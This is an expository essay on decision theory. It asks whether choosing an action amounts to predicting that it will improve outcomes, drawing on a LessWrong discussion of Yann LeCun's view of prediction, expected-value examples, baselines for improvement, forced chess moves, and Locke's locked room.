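# Does choosing an action amount to predicting that it will improve outcomes?

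## The claim and four ways of reading it

Decision theory is the study of how people, firms and machines choose among actions, and how they ought to. In most versions of the theory, the chooser works out what each action would probably lead to and takes the one with the best prospects. Some people conclude that every choice contains a prediction that the chosen action will make things go better. A few hold that choosing is just a kind of predicting. Others say that choosing and predicting are different acts, judged by different standards. They point to people who choose without expecting any improvement, and to people who foresee what would help but do something else. Philosophers of action, game theorists, and people who build or discuss artificial intelligence argue over versions of the same question.

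An exchange from December 2013 shows how the two sides can misunderstand each other. On 9 December, Lever (2013), in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)*, reported that Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of deep learning, to head a new AI centre. Two days later, Shmi (2013) posted *LINK: AI Researcher Yann LeCun on AI function* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post quoted LeCun's interview with the technology news site The Register: "In some ways you could say intelligence is all about prediction." LeCun added that an intelligent being can foresee what will happen in the world more accurately and further ahead than others. Shmi took this to be a view of AI as a prediction tool, and contrasted it with AI as an optimiser, a system that pushes the world towards some goal.

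One commenter thought LeCun's remark was true without exception. The commenter argued that a program that could predict what a person was about to type would be as intelligent as that person, at least in that domain, and could post in the person's place. The commenter challenged the others to name an intelligent solution that one could not regard as a prediction. When somebody offered chess, the commenter answered that an ideal chess player simply predicts which move is optimal, and that an ideal predictor of the best next move would be the strongest possible player.

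Another participant tried to settle the question with definitions. A predictor has observed a process for t steps and estimates what will happen at step t+1. A decision maker has a utility function, which scores possible series of outcomes from step t+1 onwards, and looks for the choice at t+1 that maximizes the score. The participant added that predictors are concerned with the past and the immediate present, and decision makers with the future. This was the weak part of the reply, since an estimate of step t+1 is also about the future. The defender of prediction objected to it, writing that one can forecast step t+X as well as step t+1 and that the decision maker "predicts the best decision, which can be taken." But forecasting further ahead does not give a predictor a utility function or let it choose the next step, and nobody in the exchange addressed these differences.

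Commenters in the same thread also argued about whether prediction can solve causal problems. One whom others called Ilya, probably the causal-inference researcher Ilya Shpitser, said it can't. They also disagreed about whether a player who predicts a master's moves must play worse than one who looks for good moves directly.

### Options, outcomes and expected value

Decision theory has a vocabulary that the disputants could have used. An option is an action the chooser can take in the situation at hand. An outcome is what happens if the chooser takes a given option, so far as the chooser cares about it. Utility is a number saying how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights, and a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of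 Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the name "expected utility" for this quantity and builds it from states of the world, S₁, S₂ and so on, exactly one of which obtains:

EV(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Here P(S₁ if A) is the chooser's credence that state S₁ holds if they take option A, and U(A and S₁) is the utility of the outcome that A and S₁ produce together. Decision theorists disagree over whether "if A" should be read in terms of what A causes or what A is evidence for. In simple cases the choice of reading makes no difference.

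The article's example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. Some invented numbers show where this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to the student, that the effort of studying subtracts 2, and that the student's credence in passing is 0.8 if they study and 0.4 if they do not.

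| Option | Utility if the student passes | Utility if the student fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 (probability 0.8) | −2 (probability 0.2) | 6.4 − 0.4 = 6 |
| Do not study | 10 (probability 0.4) | 0 (probability 0.6) | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The student noticed only that, in each column, the utility in the bottom row is 2 greater than the one in the top row. The student overlooked that studying shifts probability from the column for failing to the column for passing. Anyone who maximises expected value will study.

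### Three things a chooser might predict

A student who opens the textbook might be making, or might already have made, any of three predictions.

One prediction is that they will study. A chooser's act credence is their credence that they will take a given option. A flatmate can also have a credence about whether the chooser will study, and it may well be more accurate.

A different prediction is that the student has a 0.8 chance of passing if they study. The student needs such a forecast for both the option they take and the one they reject, so at least one of the two forecasts is about something that never happens.

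The last is that studying is the best option. This depends on the student's utilities as well as on the probabilities, so it is not a forecast of the same sort. Another student could have the same credences but value a pass at only 4. For that student, studying has an expected value of 1.2 and not studying 1.6, so not studying is the best option. The two students disagree about what to do even though they agree about what would follow from each option, and neither has made a mistake.

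These predictions can vary independently. A student may be nearly certain that they will not study, yet be confident that they would pass if they did and think studying is the best option. Another student may be sure that they will study, because a parent is watching, but have no opinion on whether it is worth the effort. The figures in the table do not include the student's credence that they will study.

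"Best" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the option has the highest expected value, or that it will turn out to have been better than the alternative. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, there is a 0.4 chance that the first student would pass either way, a 0.2 chance that they would fail either way, and a 0.4 chance that studying makes the difference. So there is a 0.6 chance that studying will turn out to be wasted effort, as the student feared. It is still the better option, because it gains 8 when it makes the difference and loses 2 when it does not. A student who understands this chooses to study while thinking it more likely than not that they would have done better by not studying. Anyone who claims that a choice predicts improvement therefore has to say which meaning they intend, because the claim is true of this student in the first sense but false in the second.

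The people on the forum were talking about different kinds of prediction. LeCun meant predicting what will happen in the world, including the consequences of actions. The argument about the program that posts in someone's place was about predicting what a person will do. The ideal chess player was supposed to predict which option is best. One participant objected that predicting an agent's actions is different from predicting the environment, and someone replied that every intelligent agent is part of the environment. That is true, but predicting what a player will do is still different from predicting what the player should do. A perfect predictor of a mediocre chess player would output mediocre moves, including blunders.

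Another comment on Shmi's post read LeCun's claim more modestly: he had only named something found in intelligence, and an optimiser needs a predictive model of the world. On this view, choice requires prediction, but the two need not be the same. LeCun's later remarks fit this reading. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Manyika published in 2026, he described using AI to design a chemical compound. The researcher first obtains a predictive model, then runs an optimisation over "action variables" to find the interventions that would give the compound the desired property. The model predicts the result of each setting of the variables, but the desired property has to be specified separately.

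### The four readings

The sentence "whoever chooses an action predicts that it will improve outcomes" can express at least four claims, even once it is clear what the chooser is supposed to predict. A counterexample to one of these claims may not refute the others.

The belief reading treats the claim as a statement about psychology. On this reading, anyone who chooses an action believes it will turn out better than some baseline, which is whatever the action's outcome is compared with. Because this is meant to be true of everyone who chooses, a single person who chooses without the belief is enough to refute it. The obvious candidates are people who act against their own judgement, such as a student who thinks studying is best but goes to the pub instead, without believing that the pub will make things go better.

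Someone who gives up the belief reading because of such people can fall back on the rationality reading, on which a *rational* chooser believes that the action will do better, though others may not. The student in the pub is then irrational, so the case is not a counterexample. Expected value also belongs with the rationality reading, because the equality of a bet's utility and its expected utility is a norm and not a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person may by mistake attach more or less utility to a bet than its expected utility warrants. Refuting the rationality reading requires a rational chooser who lacks the belief. Ties look promising, because an option maximises utility if its utility equals or exceeds that of every other option, so a chooser may rationally take one of two equally good options without believing it better than the other.

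The as-if reading requires only that an observer can describe the choices as if the chooser believed that each would do better, whatever actually goes on in the chooser's mind. Representation theorems make this idea precise. If a person's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, then there exist a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities agree with those preferences. One of the constraints is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A commuter who boards the same train every morning without thinking may satisfy every constraint, and such functions then exist even if the commuter has never estimated anything. Facts about the commuter's thoughts therefore cannot refute the as-if reading, but some patterns of choice can. If a diner steadily prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup, no assignment of expected values fits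 those preferences, because soup would need a higher value than itself.

The identity reading is the strongest of the four. On this reading, the choice is itself a prediction, either that the action is best or that one will do it. A prediction without a choice, or a choice without a prediction, would be a counterexample. The flatmate who correctly predicts that the student will study, and correctly judges that studying is best for the student, has made both predictions but has chosen nothing. A defender will reply that only the chooser's *own* prediction counts as the choice. That reply answers the flatmate case, but the student in the pub still refutes the first form of the reading, having judged that studying was their own best option and chosen otherwise. The second form is harder to refute, because someone who has sincerely decided to study normally expects to study.

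### How one sentence moves between the readings

The forum defender's phrase, that the decision maker predicts the best decision, draws its plausibility from each of these readings in turn. Much of that plausibility depends on the word "ideal". An ideal chess player, by definition, always recognises the best move and plays it. Such a player believes that the move is best, is rational to believe it, and behaves as an observer would expect of someone who believed it. The player's judgement and choice also never differ. All four readings fit, so the example gives no reason to prefer one. Ordinary players are a more useful example because their judgement and choice can differ. A tired player who sees that a dull defensive move is best, but plays a showy sacrifice anyway, has predicted the best decision and made a different one.

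The defender's other argument is that an ideal predictor of the best move would be the strongest possible player. A device that names the best move in every position produces the same list of moves as a player who always plays the best move, so one can describe the player as a predictor. This is the as-if reading. The identity reading needs the extra premise that whatever yields the same moves is doing the same thing, and the defender gave no argument for it. The argument also leaves out the step from naming moves to playing them. Somebody has to adopt the policy of playing whatever move the device names, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.

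The defender's list of examples suggests a still looser reading, in which "predict" means little more than "arrive at the answer". Besides the best chess move, the list included predicting the solution of a partial differential equation, the best method of solving it, how a process might behave, and what an enciphered message is about. Only the behaviour of the process need lie in the future, since the equation already determines its solutions and somebody has already written the message. Another participant objected that search is separate from prediction, since a search can be enormous even when each candidate is easy to evaluate. The reply was that prediction covers search when what one predicts is the result of the search, which would also make long division a form of prediction, because one can predict the quotient.

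This usage allows no counterexample. Any intelligent feat a critic describes involves arriving at some result, and that result then counts as what the agent "predicted". The defender was right to call the equation of prediction with intelligence "almost tautological, but inescapable", since a tautology rules nothing out and so can't be refuted. The as-if reading can become empty in the same way. A defender can remove the circle in the diner's preferences by saying that soup chosen over salad is a different outcome from soup passed over for pie, and can explain away any other awkward pattern similarly. The as-if reading therefore has content only if someone fixes what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices.

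## Improvement compared with what?

An improvement is always relative to a baseline, so the claim that choosing an action amounts to predicting an improvement has no definite meaning until its defender names the baseline. For example, a patient's health is now 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without treatment it will fall to 20. A drug would leave it at 30, and surgery would leave it at 35. The patient cares only about this number and is certain of all three forecasts, so each figure is also the option's expected value, and the patient chooses surgery.

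The patient might compare surgery with at least four things: their present health, doing nothing, the next-best option, and what they expected before they decided. The last depends on their act credences, meaning how likely they thought they were to choose each option, though some philosophers deny that a person who is still deliberating can have such credences. If the patient had given themselves a 50 per cent chance of choosing surgery, 30 per cent of choosing the drug and 20 per cent of choosing no treatment, their prior expectation was 0.5 × 35 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 30.5.

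| Option | Health afterwards | Compared with the present (50) | Compared with doing nothing (20) | Compared with the best alternative | Compared with the prior expectation (30.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 35 | −15 | +15 | +5 | +4.5 |
| Drug | 30 | −20 | +10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| No treatment | 20 | −30 | 0 | −15 | −10.5 |

If asked whether surgery will make things better, this patient could truthfully answer either "yes" or "no" based on the same forecast.

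### The present and doing nothing

If the baseline is the present, the claim is false of anyone who chooses a lesser evil. Every option in the table leaves the patient worse off than they are now, but surgery is still the sensible choice. The same baseline also credits actions with improvements that would have happened anyway. Suppose someone with a cold has a health score of 60 and would return to 90 without treatment. They take an antibiotic, which does nothing for the cold and upsets their stomach, and they end up at 88. That is 28 points better than before, but 2 points worse than if they hadn't taken the antibiotic.

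Comparing with doing nothing removes that error and fits how some decision theorists talk about improvement. Causal decision theory judges options by what they would bring about. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, sums it up as the advice to do your best to improve the world in which you find yourself. The patient is in a world where their health is about to fall, and surgery improves that world by 15 compared with doing nothing.

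But it is often unclear what counts as doing nothing. If the patient is already on a drip that would hold their health at 33, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the drip in or giving no treatment at all. Surgery is 2 better than leaving the drip in and 15 better than giving no treatment. Doing nothing may also be the best option. A doctor who rightly leaves a harmless mole alone does not expect this to turn out better than doing nothing.

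### The next-best option

For someone choosing between treatments, the most useful comparison is usually with the best alternative. A patient who couldn't have surgery would take the drug instead, so they would lose 5, not 15.

On this baseline, the claim is nearly true by definition. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, calls an action optimal if no alternative has a higher expected value. An optimal action therefore has a higher expected value than the next-best one, unless the two tie. The size of the improvement depends on the alternatives. If a second hospital offers an operation that would leave the patient at 34, the improvement from choosing the original surgery shrinks from 5 to 1, although the patient ends up just as healthy.

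Pollock also points out that an action's expected value leaves out the chance that one will fail to perform it. In his example, someone would enjoy a film more than a book but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bus strike will stop them from reaching the cinema. Similarly, if there is a 50 per cent chance that a strike will cancel the patient's operation, and it would then be too late for the drug, deciding on surgery is worth 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 20 = 27.5. Having surgery is still 5 better than having the drug, but deciding on surgery is 2.5 worse than deciding on the drug, provided that the drug is certain to be available. So a prediction about the operation differs from a prediction about the decision to have it. In the examples below, choosers can be sure of carrying out what they decide.

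### What the chooser expected beforehand

The prior expectation in the table is an average of the options' expected values, weighted by the act credences. The best option can never fall below this average. To prove it, let the options have expected values v₁, …, vₙ, and let the act credences be p₁, …, pₙ, which add up to 1. Write m for the highest expected value and M for the average, p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ. Because the credences add up to 1, m is the same as p₁m + … + pₙm. Subtracting M gives:

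m − M = p₁(m − v₁) + … + pₙ(m − vₙ)

No credence is negative, and no bracket is negative because no option has a value above m, so the sum is zero or more. It is zero only if all the probability already lay on options with the value m, and only then does the best option's value equal the prior average. For the patient, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.5.

Each term is the chance that the chooser would have taken a given option, multiplied by what they would have lost by taking it. So the improvement over expectation measures how badly the chooser thought they might choose. A patient who was sure they would have surgery expected 35 and gains nothing by choosing it. A patient who was sure they would refuse treatment but then has surgery gains 15. On this baseline, people who are certain they will choose well never predict an improvement.

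The same average appears in a model of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993), a paper about the model, calls it the utility of the "status quo", meaning the chooser's present state of indecision, not the present state of the world. At each step the chooser may raise an option's probability only if the option's utility is above this average. The web page *Deliberation Dynamics* simulates one such rule. An option's "covetability" is the amount by which its utility exceeds the average, or zero if it doesn't. To find an option's new probability, the chooser multiplies its old probability by a constant k, adds its covetability, and divides the result by k plus the sum of all the covetabilities.

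With k = 10, the patient's credence in surgery goes from 0.5 to (5 + 4.5) / 14.5, or about 0.66. The average rises from 30.5 to about 31.9, so surgery's advantage over the average falls from 4.5 to 3.1. Further steps bring the average closer to 35. The patient's forecasts about the treatments have not changed, but the predicted improvement shrinks toward zero as they make up their mind.

The proof compares values and credences that the chooser has at the same moment. After new information arrives, even the best option can be worth less than the chooser expected earlier. Suppose that surgery would leave the patient at either 60 or 10, with equal probability, that the drug would leave them at 30, and that a free scan can reveal how surgery would turn out. The patient would have surgery after a good scan and take the drug after a bad one. Before the scan, a patient who is sure of choosing well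 expects (60 + 30) / 2 = 45, compared with 35 if they had to choose without it. Skyrms describes the general theorem in *The Value of Knowledge*. In a standard version of decision theory, choosers who work out their prospects in advance never expect to do worse by learning something before they decide than by deciding without it. But if the scan is bad, the best option is worth 30, which is 15 less than the patient expected before it.

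Deciding can give the chooser new information. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo at midnight. Death, who is good at predicting where he will be, is waiting for him in one of the two cities. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, gives dying a utility of −10 and surviving 0. While the man is evenly undecided, each city has an expected value of −5, so the average of the two is also −5. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is there too. If Death never errs, going to Aleppo is then worth −10, which is below the earlier average. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the general mechanism as a feedback loop in which the chooser's credences about what they will do are evidence about the world. That evidence can change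 the expected utilities, which can change the credences again.

Schwarz adds that the average may not be what an undecided person should expect. If Death can also foresee how the man's indecision will end, the man is certain to die whichever way he goes. He should then expect −10 while undecided, although the two options average −5.

### When the baseline changes the choice

The choice of baseline doesn't change what the patient should do. Surgery still ranks first whether we subtract 50, 20 or 30.5 from every option's value or compare each option with its best alternative. Wedgwood notes in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* that the zero point of the utility scale is irrelevant in causal decision theory. One can even use a different zero for each state of nature, meaning each way the facts beyond the chooser's control might be.

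The baseline can matter to a theory that treats the choice as evidence about those facts, as Wedgwood's own theory does. In an example he takes from Andy Egan, a person can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. The person would like all psychopaths dead unless they are one themselves, and is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press. Pressing is worth −100 if the person is a psychopath and +10 if not, and not pressing is worth 0 either way.

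Wedgwood first uses the midpoint between the two options' values in each state as the baseline. If the person is a psychopath, the midpoint is −50, so pressing scores −50. If they are not, the midpoint is 5, so refraining scores −5. Someone who presses is almost certainly a psychopath and someone who refrains almost certainly is not, so refraining is better, at −5 compared with −50. If the baseline is instead the worse option in each state, pressing scores 0 for a psychopath and refraining scores 0 for anyone else, so the theory no longer favours either. Wedgwood rejects that baseline because it leaves out an obvious reason not to press.

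With more than two options, Wedgwood considers using the average of them all as the benchmark, but finds that absurd options distort it. For example, most people could give all their money to the politician they most despise. Including enough such options can reverse the ranking of two sensible ones, so he suggests leaving out any option that the chooser is virtually certain never to take. This rule is unnecessary if the average is weighted by the chooser's credence that they will take each option, because an option with zero probability contributes nothing.

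Someone who aims at the largest improvement may also end up with a much worse outcome. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen which he will choose. The man will be tortured if he goes to Homs. If Dionysos foresaw Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities. If he foresaw one of those, he will meet the man there and do something mildly unpleasant to him. Gallow, commenting on the post, changes the numbers slightly. Going to Homs now probably leads to −20 instead of the −30 the man would have got in the other cities, an improvement of 10. Going to Aleppo probably leads to −1 instead of the −10 he would have got in Homs, an improvement of 9. Gallow concludes that the man should go to Homs. This is consistent with Gallow's view that one should ignore any news about how good things are before one acts,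 but it means the man should accept torture for one extra unit of improvement.

### Probably better and better on average

The answer depends on what "predict" means as well as what "improve" means. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 5 has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Somebody who maximises expected value will therefore take it if the only alternative is to do nothing and stay at 0. But they correctly think it will probably leave them worse off, so their honest prediction is that they will lose 5.

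The reverse bet has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 5 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. It will probably leave the chooser better off, but its expected value is −5.5, so they should refuse it. A probable improvement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice to be rational.

Repetition explains part of the appeal of the long shot. Anyone who takes seven independent long shots has about a 52 per cent chance of winning at least once, and a single win puts them 70 ahead over the series. They can therefore predict that each bet will probably lose but that the series will probably make a profit. But the argument for taking a single long shot does not depend on taking six more.

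The name "expected value" is misleading here. Feldman (2006) warns in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that an action's expected utility is not the utility the agent expects it to have. The long shot has an expected value of 5.5, but nobody who takes it expects to gain 5.5, since the only possible results are +100 and −5.

A defender might retreat to a weaker claim: a rational chooser at least thinks that the chosen option *could* turn out to be the best. A medical example that Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, made well known rules this out as well. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces its structure to an earlier book by Donald Regan. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient John one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug B will certainly cure him partially.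 Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill has no idea which is which. Smith gives values that Michael Zimmerman assigned to the outcomes:

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 or −100, equally likely | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 for certain | 40 |
| Drug C | 50 or −100, equally likely | −25 |
| No drug | 0 for certain | 0 |

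Jill should obviously give drug B. Yet she is certain that it is not the best of the four, because either A or C would do 10 better. The student in the exam example only thought it more likely than not that another option would have turned out better.

Some philosophers would say that Jill objectively ought to give whichever drug would cure John completely, and subjectively ought to give drug B. Zimmerman rejects this double answer because Jill wants to know what to do. Jackson's own explanation is that a guide to action must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind" (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*), and the agent may not know which option would have the best results. Whichever account of "ought" is right, a sensible doctor gives drug B without believing that it will turn out best.

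Jill believes that drug B is a better bet than either drug A or drug C. Compared with each of them, B is equally likely to be 10 worse or 140 better, which is 65 better on average. B is sure to be worse only when she compares it with "whichever drug would in fact be best", and she can't use that description to choose a drug because she doesn't know which one it fits.

For a rational chooser, then, the claim holds only in a modest form. By their own credences and utilities, no other option has a higher expected value than the one they choose, though some may tie with it. The choice is therefore no worse in expectation than doing nothing, if that is an option, and no worse than the prior average at that moment. It does not follow that things will be better than they are now, or that the chosen option will probably turn out better than another.

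Even this version describes an idealised chooser. Feldman observes that a real doctor in Jill's position would have far more than four options, since at least 24,000 prescription drugs are available in the United States, and each option might have thousands of possible outcomes to which she has never assigned a value. She can't have calculated all those expected values, but Jackson would not require her to. Heydari Fard reports that Jackson thinks someone who acts spontaneously still acts on beliefs, though without consciously reviewing them. That may be enough for a doctor who compares a few salient treatments, but it doesn't give her beliefs about all the other drugs.

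Smith describes a doctor, Harry, who seems to break even the modest rule. Harry's patient has a tremor, which he can leave untreated or treat with F or G. He knows the possible outcomes but has no way to estimate their probabilities. The worst outcome without treatment has a value of −30, while the worst outcomes of F and G, which include losing the use of a hand, have values of −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells him that leaving the tremor untreated does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor might still leave it untreated, to avoid the risk of a terrible outcome.

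Whether Harry is a counterexample depends on whose probabilities the colleague used. If they were the colleague's own, Harry may be in Jill's position. He might think it equally likely that F is worth 7 and G −100, or the reverse. Each treatment then has an expected value of −46.5 for him. If doing nothing is worth −24, it is the best option by his own estimate, although he is sure that one of the treatments is better by his colleague's. But Smith's Harry has no such credences, and so no expected values of his own to compare. The modest claim therefore can't apply to him unless rationality requires him to form such credences.

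## When only one action is available

On the modest version of the claim, a rational chooser takes an option that no other option beats in expected value. If there is only one option, this is automatically true of it, however bad it is. Suppose a chess player is in check and has only one legal move, setting aside resignation for now. Whether that move wins a rook or loses to checkmate two moves later, no other move has a higher expected value, because there is no other move. Pollock defines an optimal action as one with no better alternative, so the move counts as optimal in both cases.

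### A forecast with no work to do

As the patient's choice of surgery showed, a ranking of options depends only on the differences between their expected values. Two differences are enough to rank three options, and n − 1 are enough to rank n. With a single option there are no differences, so its value cannot affect which option to take.

Two of the baselines from the last section also fail here. There is no next-best option to compare the move with. And a player who knows that only one move is available has an act credence of 1 in making it, so their prior expectation is the value of that move, and the improvement over it is zero.

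An observer therefore learns nothing about the player's estimates or preferences from the move. The as-if reading is true here only because every assignment of probabilities and utilities fits the move, including one in which the player is trying to lose.

A chess player with only one legal move can still predict the move's value, and the prediction can be right or wrong. But the prediction doesn't affect the choice, because the player will make the same move whether they expect to lose a rook or win one.

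The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have changed their minds about whether it should predict outcomes when only one move is legal. A contributor, jhellis3 (2013), in *Dev Builds » 20130304-0730*, made the program stop searching in that case, explaining that "There is no point searching a move that is forced." Seven years later Jellouli (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200606-1358*, restored a search of about a millisecond. Without any search, the program could report a misleading score, such as a forced mate in a drawn position, which could lead to a game being ended early and awarded the wrong result.

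That November, VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20201107-1548*, let the program spend up to half a second on a move when it was the only one available. In tests, a version that spent the usual amount of time on such moves won 2,458 and lost 2,357 of 22,472 fast games, and won 1,736 and lost 1,682 of 37,880 slower ones. The rest were draws. The extra time made almost no difference to playing strength, but VandeVondele wanted it so that the reported scores would be reasonable.

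Predicting what an only move will lead to can also help with later choices. In *Single legal move*, on a forum for chess programmers, bob pointed out that a program that plays its only move at once may have nothing to ponder while the opponent thinks. A human player who sees that the only move loses a rook can likewise start planning how to manage without it.

### Is it a choice at all?

Some would say that the player chose nothing, because choosing requires alternatives. If so, the forced move is not a counterexample to the claim that every choice predicts an improvement. But the player understood the position and intentionally moved the king to the only square available, so some intentional actions would not be choices, and the claim would not apply to them.

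Others would say that the player chose the move without predicting any improvement. If so, the belief reading is false. The modest form of the rationality reading still holds, but it rules nothing out. A defender of the identity reading might answer that the player predicted that the move was best. But anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell that the only legal move is the best one without knowing who is winning.

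Whether the player's move counts as a choice is partly a matter of words. A more substantial reply is that nobody ever has just one option, since one can always refuse, delay or not try. LessWrong's introduction to decision theory treats even doing nothing as an action, "the null action". If this is right, the player was comparing the move with something else, and the forecast had a role in the decision after all. Whether it is right depends on why only one action seems to be available.

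People who want to escape blame often say "I had no choice" or "There was no other option", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) observes. They may mean quite different things by these phrases.

| The only action that is … | Example | What else the person could do | Does a forecast of value help to select the action? |
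|---|---|---|---|
| physically possible | A prisoner in chains stays in the cell | Nothing that gets them out | No |
| believed possible | A hotel guest fleeing a fire knows of one staircase | Take a second staircase they have never noticed | Not between the staircases |
| permissible | A chess player has one legal move | Push the king to an illegal square | Not once the player has accepted the rules |
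| acceptable | A shopkeeper hands over the till at gunpoint | Refuse, and perhaps die | Yes, because it rules out refusing |

The shopkeeper is not a counterexample to the claim, because refusing is still possible, even if it is unacceptable. The shopkeeper rejects that option because of what would probably follow. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) anticipates a similar objection, that a man threatened with an intolerable penalty can still defy the threat and accept the punishment.

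### Forced moves and zugzwang

Chess players use "forced" both for an only legal move and for an only good one. The philosopher Alva Noë uses the looser sense in NHPR's *forced moves define our freedom* (2012). He writes that if he attacks one of your pieces, he knows your next move, because you have only one, which is to defend the piece. In fact you may have thirty legal moves, several of which may defend it. Noë's point is that good players are predictable because they respond to what the position requires. But to do that, they have to see what will happen if they don't. Suppose a player rates saving an attacked queen at −1 and any other move at −9. If they then notice that one of the other moves gives checkmate, they will play that instead. Players need a forecast to identify this kind of forced move, whereas they can identify an only legal move from the rules alone.

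Zugzwang, German for being compelled to move, is a different case, in which any move will damage the player's game but the rules of chess forbid passing. Suppose the only pieces left are two kings and two pawns. White's pawn on e4 and Black's on e5 block each other. Each king, White's on f5 and Black's on d4, guards its own pawn and attacks the other. If it is White's turn, White has five legal moves, all with the king. Each leaves the e4 pawn unguarded, so Black takes it and wins. If White could pass, Black would have to leave the e5 pawn unguarded, and White would win.

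White has five options here rather than one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each option is worth 0 against a perfect opponent. Against a beginner their values may differ, and White might choose a move because they think it gives Black a chance to go wrong. Zugzwang is therefore consistent with the modest claim, but it refutes the claim that a chooser expects to do better by acting than by doing nothing, since White is sure that passing would have been better than any legal move.

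With White to move, the position is already lost. A position is worth as much to the player whose turn it is as the best move available, so playing that move can't make the position worse. White's moves do harm only compared with passing, which the rules do not allow.

A player who has one legal move can also resign or let the clock run out. Resigning scores 0. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the opponent will blunder into a draw, which is worth half a point, playing on has an expected score of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The player should play on if they would give up less than 0.01 points to avoid another hour at the board, and resign if they would give up more. The forecast therefore affects the choice between playing on and resigning, but it still plays no part in choosing which move to play.

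### What counts as an option

Someone who holds that there is always another option can't simply invent one. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines a person who can turn left or right at a junction. If flying off into the sky were also listed as an option, it might well have the highest expected value, and decision theory would then recommend it. Schwarz therefore suggests that something is an option only if the person can make it happen.

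On Schwarz's account, a person can do something, in the sense that matters for decision theory, if some decision available to them would bring it about. A decision is available if some possible variation in the person's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Schwarz compares the hiker at the junction with someone who has fallen out of a helicopter. Which way the hiker turns depends on what the hiker believes and wants, but the other person will hit the ground whatever they believe or want. Other senses of "can" are irrelevant here. In one sense, a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano around. If determinism is true, there is also a sense in which nobody can do anything except what they actually do.

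By this test, the person falling from the helicopter has no choice about whether to fall, so the claim about choices does not apply. They may be certain they will hit the ground, but they have only predicted this, not chosen it. The chess player does have a choice, because a player with different desires would resign. Schwarz admits that "possible variation" is vague. For instance, it isn't clear whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation in the desires of someone terrified of spiders.

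The chooser's beliefs about her options also matter. In another of Schwarz's cases, a woman thinks her options are A and B, but they are actually A and C. Both B and C have a higher expected value than A. It would be odd to say that rationality requires C, which she doesn't know about, or B, which she can't do. A is the only option she both has and believes she has, but she thinks she could also do B, and she estimates that B is better.

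She may not even be able to *try* to do B, because what a person can try to do depends on their beliefs as well as on the state of the world. Pollock once thought that trying was always possible, but he gives a counterexample. Suppose he shows you a wooden block, throws it into an incinerator, and asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. Even if he has tricked you and the block is intact, you can't try to paint it while you believe it has burned. But if it has burned and you think it is sitting in front of a set of paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by flipping the switch.

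A chooser may also be unsure whether they will be able to try an action, which puts them between having one option and having two. Pollock supposes that you will get ten dollars whatever you do. Doing A would bring another ten, but there is a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it. Doing B would bring one more dollar for certain. Pollock multiplies the extra amount by the chance of being able to try, which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A and 1 × 1 = 1 for B, so you should choose A.

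He measures the extra amount against a "null action", which means doing none of the listed alternatives, but he does not assume that the null action is always available. It may be only a baseline for the calculation, so being able to compare an action with doing nothing does not show that doing nothing is an option. For example, a chess player in zugzwang can estimate the value of passing even though the rules don't allow it.

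### The locked room

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), described a man who falls asleep and wakes up in a room with someone he has been longing to see. He is delighted and stays, not knowing that the door is locked. Locke thinks the man stays voluntarily, although he is not at liberty to leave.

Suppose that the man values staying at 10 and leaving at 2. He has a forecast for each, and the difference explains why he stays in his chair. If he had found the company dull, he would have got up and tried the door. He therefore had two options, sitting still and trying the door, although both would have left him in the room. The claim holds for him because he chose what he expected to be better, even though he wrongly thought that he could leave. His forecast about leaving concerned something that never happened,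 but so does any forecast about a rejected option.

Some commentators doubt that the man's will can cause him to stay in the room, since the locked door would have kept him there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* replies on Locke's behalf that an event can have two causes, each sufficient by itself. On this view, the man stays both because he wants to and because the door is locked.

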